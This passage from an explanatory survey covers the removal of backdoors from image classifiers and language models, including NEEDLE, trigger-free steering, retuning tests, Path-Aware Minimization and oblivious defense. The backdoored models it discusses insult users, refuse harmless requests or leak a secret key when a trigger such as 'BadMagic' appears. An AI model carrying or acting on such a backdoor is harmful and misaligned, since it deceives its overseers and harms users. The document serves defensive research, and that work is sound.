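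NEEDLE edits the middle and later layers in order. Each edit changes the input to the following layers, so the method recalculates the activations after every layer and makes a small correction to preserve the refusal components.

Kim and colleagues tested it on two models with 4 billion parameters. The backdoors produced an insult, a refusal of harmless requests, or a line of code containing a secret key. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a phrase such as "Current year: 2024". To measure side effects, they used several ability tests and the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p and p′ of each possible next token before and after the repair:

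KL = sum of p · log(p / p′)

A KL divergence of 0.03 is equivalent to shifting an even choice between two tokens to 62% and 38%, and 0.5 is equivalent to shifting it to about 90% and 10%. The table gives averages over six combinations of trigger and target. Capability loss is the relative drop in test scores, so a negative number is an improvement. BD-VAX uses sets of clean and deliberately backdoored models to find suspicious components, suppresses those components, and then fine-tunes the model.

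| Method | Gemma: ASR | Capability loss | KL | Qwen: ASR | Capability loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.5% | – | – | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | 69.3% | −0.8% | 0.54 | 65.4% | −2.0% | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts | 29.4% | −0.7% | 0.50 | 29.6% | −1.9% | 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | 0.64 | 63.3% | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | 0.73 | 27.8% | −3.9% | 0.69 |
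| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.03 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 0.11 |

Fine-tuning on triggered prompts is the most relevant comparison because, like NEEDLE, it requires the trigger. Its average ASR of about 30% comes almost entirely from the code backdoor, where ASR remained at 84% to 92%, compared with 0% for NEEDLE. On the insult and refusal backdoors, fine-tuning left an ASR of at most 1%, which is better than NEEDLE in most cases. The code backdoor responds only to programming requests, but the fine-tuning used 100 general instructions, whereas NEEDLE estimated its direction from programming prompts. Fine-tuning on triggered programming requests might have matched NEEDLE's result.

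NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changes the rest of the model less. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts removed the refusal backdoor but raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. The refusal backdoor was also NEEDLE's hardest case, with an ASR of up to 15.5%, because the backdoor's target is a refusal and b lies close to the directions NEEDLE protects. To reduce the overlap, Kim and colleagues estimated b for this backdoor by giving the model the same ordinary answer after both versions of each prompt.

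All of this assumes that the defender knows the exact trigger and where it goes in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner often recovers only part of a trigger, and Kim and colleagues leave combining scanning with removal to future work. A partial trigger that activates the backdoor might give nearly the same direction as the full trigger, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Steering without the trigger

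If a general direction for bad behaviour worked as well as b, the defender wouldn't need the trigger. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) suggested such a direction might exist. It built probes from the difference between a model's activations on opposite answers to simple questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. These probes detected when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave.

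In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models using this kind of direction. They built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along it. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better.

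The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, since a probe can detect a sign that the backdoor doesn't need.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to score the right option above the others, while a written answer may need hundreds of acceptable tokens in a row. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, only about 13% of 200-token answers would have no such errors.

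The problem may affect other repairs too. Bouger and colleagues checked their models on three multiple-choice tests, so their evidence that removal does little harm is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues included written mathematics, programming and instruction-following tests, and Iwahana and colleagues had another language model grade written answers.

### Beyond fixed phrases

The methods differ in what the defender must know and in how widely researchers have tested them.

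| Method | What the defender needs | Largest model | Triggers tested | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR, in the test by Iwahana and colleagues | The kind of bad behaviour | 8 billion | Random string, style, sentence structure | 8% to 59% |
| Planted backdoor with the same aim | The attacker's aim | 32 billion | Words, styles, sentence structures | 0% to 7% |
| Removing one of eight backdoors | A known backdoor in the same model | 8 billion | Three rare words | Near 0% to near 100% |
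| BackFlush | Clean training data, and a clean model for detection | 1 to 8 billion (unclear) | Typos, repeated words, phrases, patterns | About 1% |
| NEEDLE | The exact trigger and its position | 4 billion (main tests) | One word, short date phrases | 0% to 15.5% |
| Steering along a general direction | Answers to six simple questions | 8 billion | Triggers in 16 models | No better than random directions |

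Planted backdoors and BackFlush have the best results on triggers that aren't fixed phrases, but those triggers are styles, sentence structures and typos, which are features of how a text is written. None of the removal results covers a trigger that depends on meaning. NEEDLE could in principle handle one if the defender knew the triggering idea and could write prompts with and without it. Finding that idea is harder, since Qin and colleagues recovered such triggers only in simple test models.

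These newer tests are also limited by model size. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models it tested, so the same repairs may not work as well on models much larger than 32 billion parameters.

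## Is the backdoor gone after removal?

Suppose a repair lowers the photograph classifier's ASR from 98% to 2%. The repair may have erased the rule, so that the classifier now treats the white square as a clean classifier would. It may have only suppressed the rule, leaving enough of it in the weights that a little more training would bring it back. Or it may have blocked the trigger only in the form the defender tested.

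The four-neuron network from the pruning example shows how a test can miss a working trigger. Retraining left it with a weight of −2 for fur, 2.3 for the white square and 0.3 for pale surfaces. A cat with the square scored −0.7, so the network answered "cat". In a photograph that shows less of the animal, the fur neuron might output 1 instead of 3. The score would then be about 3 with the square and −1.7 without it, so adding the square would still change the answer from "cat" to "truck". A defender who tested only photographs with a lot of visible fur would measure an ASR of 0%.

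### Retraining a repaired network

A retuning test helps to show whether a repair erased the backdoor or only suppressed it. The tester briefly retrains a copy of the repaired network on ordinary images and a few triggered ones with the attacker's label. A clean network learns almost nothing about the trigger from so few examples. If the repaired network learns the trigger much faster than a clean one, it has probably kept part of the backdoor.

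In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), three fine-tuning methods (I-BAU, FT-SAM and their own FST) and BTI-DBF's repair, which trains on reconstructed triggers. For comparison, they also retrained a clean network and a backdoored one that had unlearned the attacker's real trigger.

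On CIFAR-10, the retraining set had 1,000 images, and retraining lasted five passes. The set included five triggered images for a checkerboard patch, one for a noise overlay, ten for a pattern that varies between images, and two for an attack that leaves the labels correct. Min and colleagues kept these numbers low because ten images with the patch would have noticeably raised even the clean network's ASR. The table gives the ASR in percent for ResNet-18 networks trained with 5% of the data poisoned.

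| Network | Average before retuning | Patch, after | Overlay, after | Varying pattern, after | Correct labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlearned with the real trigger | 1.3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 55 | 83 | 98 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 79 | 72 | 98 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 100 |

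A single image with the overlay raised the attack success rate of the FST network from under 1% to almost 100%. Min and colleagues report that, across their tests, the rate returned to about 82% on average after ANP and 85% after FST.

There were exceptions. On the deeper ResNet-50, the patch backdoor returned to only 18% after I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data, ANP's network stayed below 1% for the overlay, compared with 3% for the clean network. Whether a repair passes this test can therefore depend on the backdoor.

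The clean network is the better of the two comparisons. Unlearning with the real trigger trains a network to ignore that trigger, so the network might resist relearning the backdoor even if it still contains traces of it.

Users often fine-tune the models they download, and a few poisoned examples in their data could make a model relearn a suppressed backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on clean data can bring a backdoor back after pruning. Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes reactivate a suppressed backdoor without access to the weights.

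### How far a repair moves the network

To find out why most repairs failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network, W₀, with those of its repaired version, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

If a weight is 3 in the backdoored network and 2.3 in the repaired one, it is 2.65 in the mixture at t = 0.5. As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one network to the other. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if the error stays low along the whole line.

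Mixing the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks caused almost no rise in error on clean images. On triggered images, the mixtures switched from the attacker's target to other answers at a point that depended on the repair. For an ordinary repaired network, the attack success rate (ASR) had passed 20% by the time backdoored weights made up about half of the mixture. For the network that had unlearned the real trigger, the ASR was still at most 2% at that point and rose only when backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

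Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave a network's weights too close to the backdoored ones. The repaired network has a low ASR, but moving its weights a short way back makes the backdoor work again. The clean images in the retuning set do little to prevent this, because the network classifies them correctly all the way back, so a few triggered images can be enough to restore the backdoor.

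### Path-Aware Minimization

If this explanation is right, a repair that moves the network further along the path should survive retuning. *Path-Aware Minimization* (PAM) tries to do this. It trains on clean images and on images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. At each step, it takes the current weights W and looks a short distance back towards the backdoored ones:

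W̃ = W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / |W₀ − W|

Here ρ sets the distance. PAM computes the gradient of the loss at W̃ but applies it to W:

new W = W − step size × gradient at W̃

The backdoor is stronger at W̃, so triggered images produce a larger loss and a larger gradient. In the repaired four-neuron network, the cat with the square has a total of −0.7, which gives "truck" a probability of 33%. Looking back by ρ = 0.5 raises the total to 1.4 and the probability to 79%. This makes the gradient for that photograph 2.4 times as large, so training continues to weaken the backdoor even after the network has started to classify the photograph as a cat.

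On the networks in the table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2% before retuning and 4.5% after. BTI-DBF used the same kind of reconstructed triggers and ended with an ASR of 69% to 100%, so the triggers alone don't explain the improvement. Min and colleagues also combined those triggers with FT-SAM, which computes its gradient at a point chosen to increase the loss rather than to move toward the backdoored network. After retuning, this combination still had an ASR of at least 92% for all four attacks, which supports their view that the direction of the look-back matters.

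PAM's result was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where the average ASR after retuning was 7.5%. (This figure is from the paper's table, but the text gives an average below 4.5% on all three datasets.) For the varying pattern, ASR was 14%, compared with 3% for a clean network, so some of that backdoor probably remained. Clean accuracy also fell from 73% to 68%.

The ASR after retuning also depends on ρ. For the CIFAR-10 overlay, it was 33% with ρ = 0.1, 10% with 0.3 and 0.3% with 0.9, while clean accuracy before retuning dropped from 94% to 92%. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks, but a defender may not know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy, which the defender can measure, above a fixed limit. All their tests used image classifiers, and they left language models to future work.

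### TrojAI's verdict

TrojAI's final report describes completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. Reese and colleagues write that repairs can reduce the threat, but that a defender can't be certain the model is clean afterwards. The programme's fidelity score can't confirm removal, because an erased backdoor and a suppressed one can get the same score.

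Their main reason is that most repairs rely on rules of thumb about how backdoors behave, and these differ between tasks. An attacker who knows the rule can train a backdoor that breaks it, as Liu and colleagues did to hide one from pruning. Reese and colleagues therefore call for methods with provable guarantees.

Repairs also need data that can be hard to get. Clean photographs are cheap, but medical images can be expensive, and attackers don't share examples of their triggers. Data from the wrong source can also weaken a repair. SRI's method for correcting activations compares each input with a set of reference images. In a separate test on traffic-sign classifiers, it left an ASR of 18% when the reference images came from the same domain as the classifier's inputs. With images from a different domain, the ASR was 29%, and clean accuracy on the backdoored models fell from 97% to 90%.

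### Removal without detection

For some simple tasks, a backdoor can provably be removed even when no efficient test can detect it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and a user needs 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 62, and asks for 7 + 62 and 5 − 62 instead of asking for 7 + 5 directly. The correct answers are 69 and 43 (modulo 100). The user then asks for 69 + 43, which gives 12. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to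 find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input x, the defender draws two random points on a straight line with x, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the output at x. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates. Each point is individually a typical random input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs will usually be right there. The defender doesn't rely on the model's answers at or near x, which the attacker may have corrupted.

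A second method produces a whole new model. It applies when each input is a list of values that are either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is close to a sum of a few products of those values. For example, the rule "answer 1 if either input is 1, and otherwise −1" is

0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂

The method requires every nonzero coefficient to have at least a certain size. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs have this property. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which products matter. An attacker can't hide a large coefficient or add a false one without making the model less accurate on average. The defender then discards the suspect model's coefficients and estimates new ones from trusted data.

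If the suspect model is accurate enough on average, the new model is guaranteed to be almost statistically indistinguishable from one drawn from a clean distribution that the attacker can't influence. This holds whatever the attacker did to the suspect model. The linear method guarantees only that each answer is very likely to lie within a set distance of a clean model's answer.

These methods don't yet cover ordinary neural networks because they need inputs spread evenly over a known range. Photographs don't meet this condition, since an image with random pixels looks like noise. The methods also need the correct outputs to be close to a simple function, which nobody has shown for the labels of photographs or the next words of a text. A defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a few labelled examples, but generally has to assume that the task has the required structure.

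The basic linear method also loses accuracy. With n input values, the suspect model must be about 20n times as accurate as the answer the defender wants. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, that is a factor of about 61,000. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this loss when the noise in the correct labels is harmless.

They also show that methods that use only a model's outputs must assume some structure in the data. If a method has to work for every data distribution, querying the suspect model is no more efficient in general than training a new model on random examples. They leave open whether real data has enough structure, and whether access to the weights would help.

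### Testing a repaired model

Without a guarantee, the owner of a repaired model has to test for all three outcomes. For the photograph classifier, the tests could be as follows:

1. Add the trigger to photographs that neither the trigger search nor the repair used, and measure the ASR for each source class. If the defender has several reconstructed triggers, keep some out of the repair and test with those too.
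2. Try near misses, such as a grey square, a smaller square, or a white one in another position. For a language model, try parts of the trigger phrase, paraphrases and other places in the prompt. Run the same inputs through a clean model, because some changes may confuse any model.
3. Retune a copy of the repaired model and a clean model of the same design on the same data. Start with one triggered example and increase the number until the clean model begins to learn the trigger. Compare the two models' ASRs after every pass, and repeat with different examples.
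4. Compare normal behaviour before and after the repair. For a classifier, this means accuracy for each class, since an average can hide a loss on real trucks. For a language model, it should include written answers and refusals of harmful requests as well as multiple-choice tests.

Suppose the repaired classifier has an ASR of 2% in the first test and 3% in the second. After retuning with five triggered photographs, its ASR is 70%, while the clean classifier's is 1%. The repair then probably suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. The owner could try another repair, or keep the model but check any data used for later fine-tuning.

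The third test is much less informative without the attacker's real trigger. Networks repaired with BTI-DBF had learned to resist its reconstructed triggers, but they quickly relearned the real ones. A defender who has only a reconstruction can test the repair method by planting a known backdoor in a clean model of the same design, repairing that model, and retuning it with the known trigger. If the known backdoor returns quickly, the defender has little reason to trust the same repair on the suspect model.
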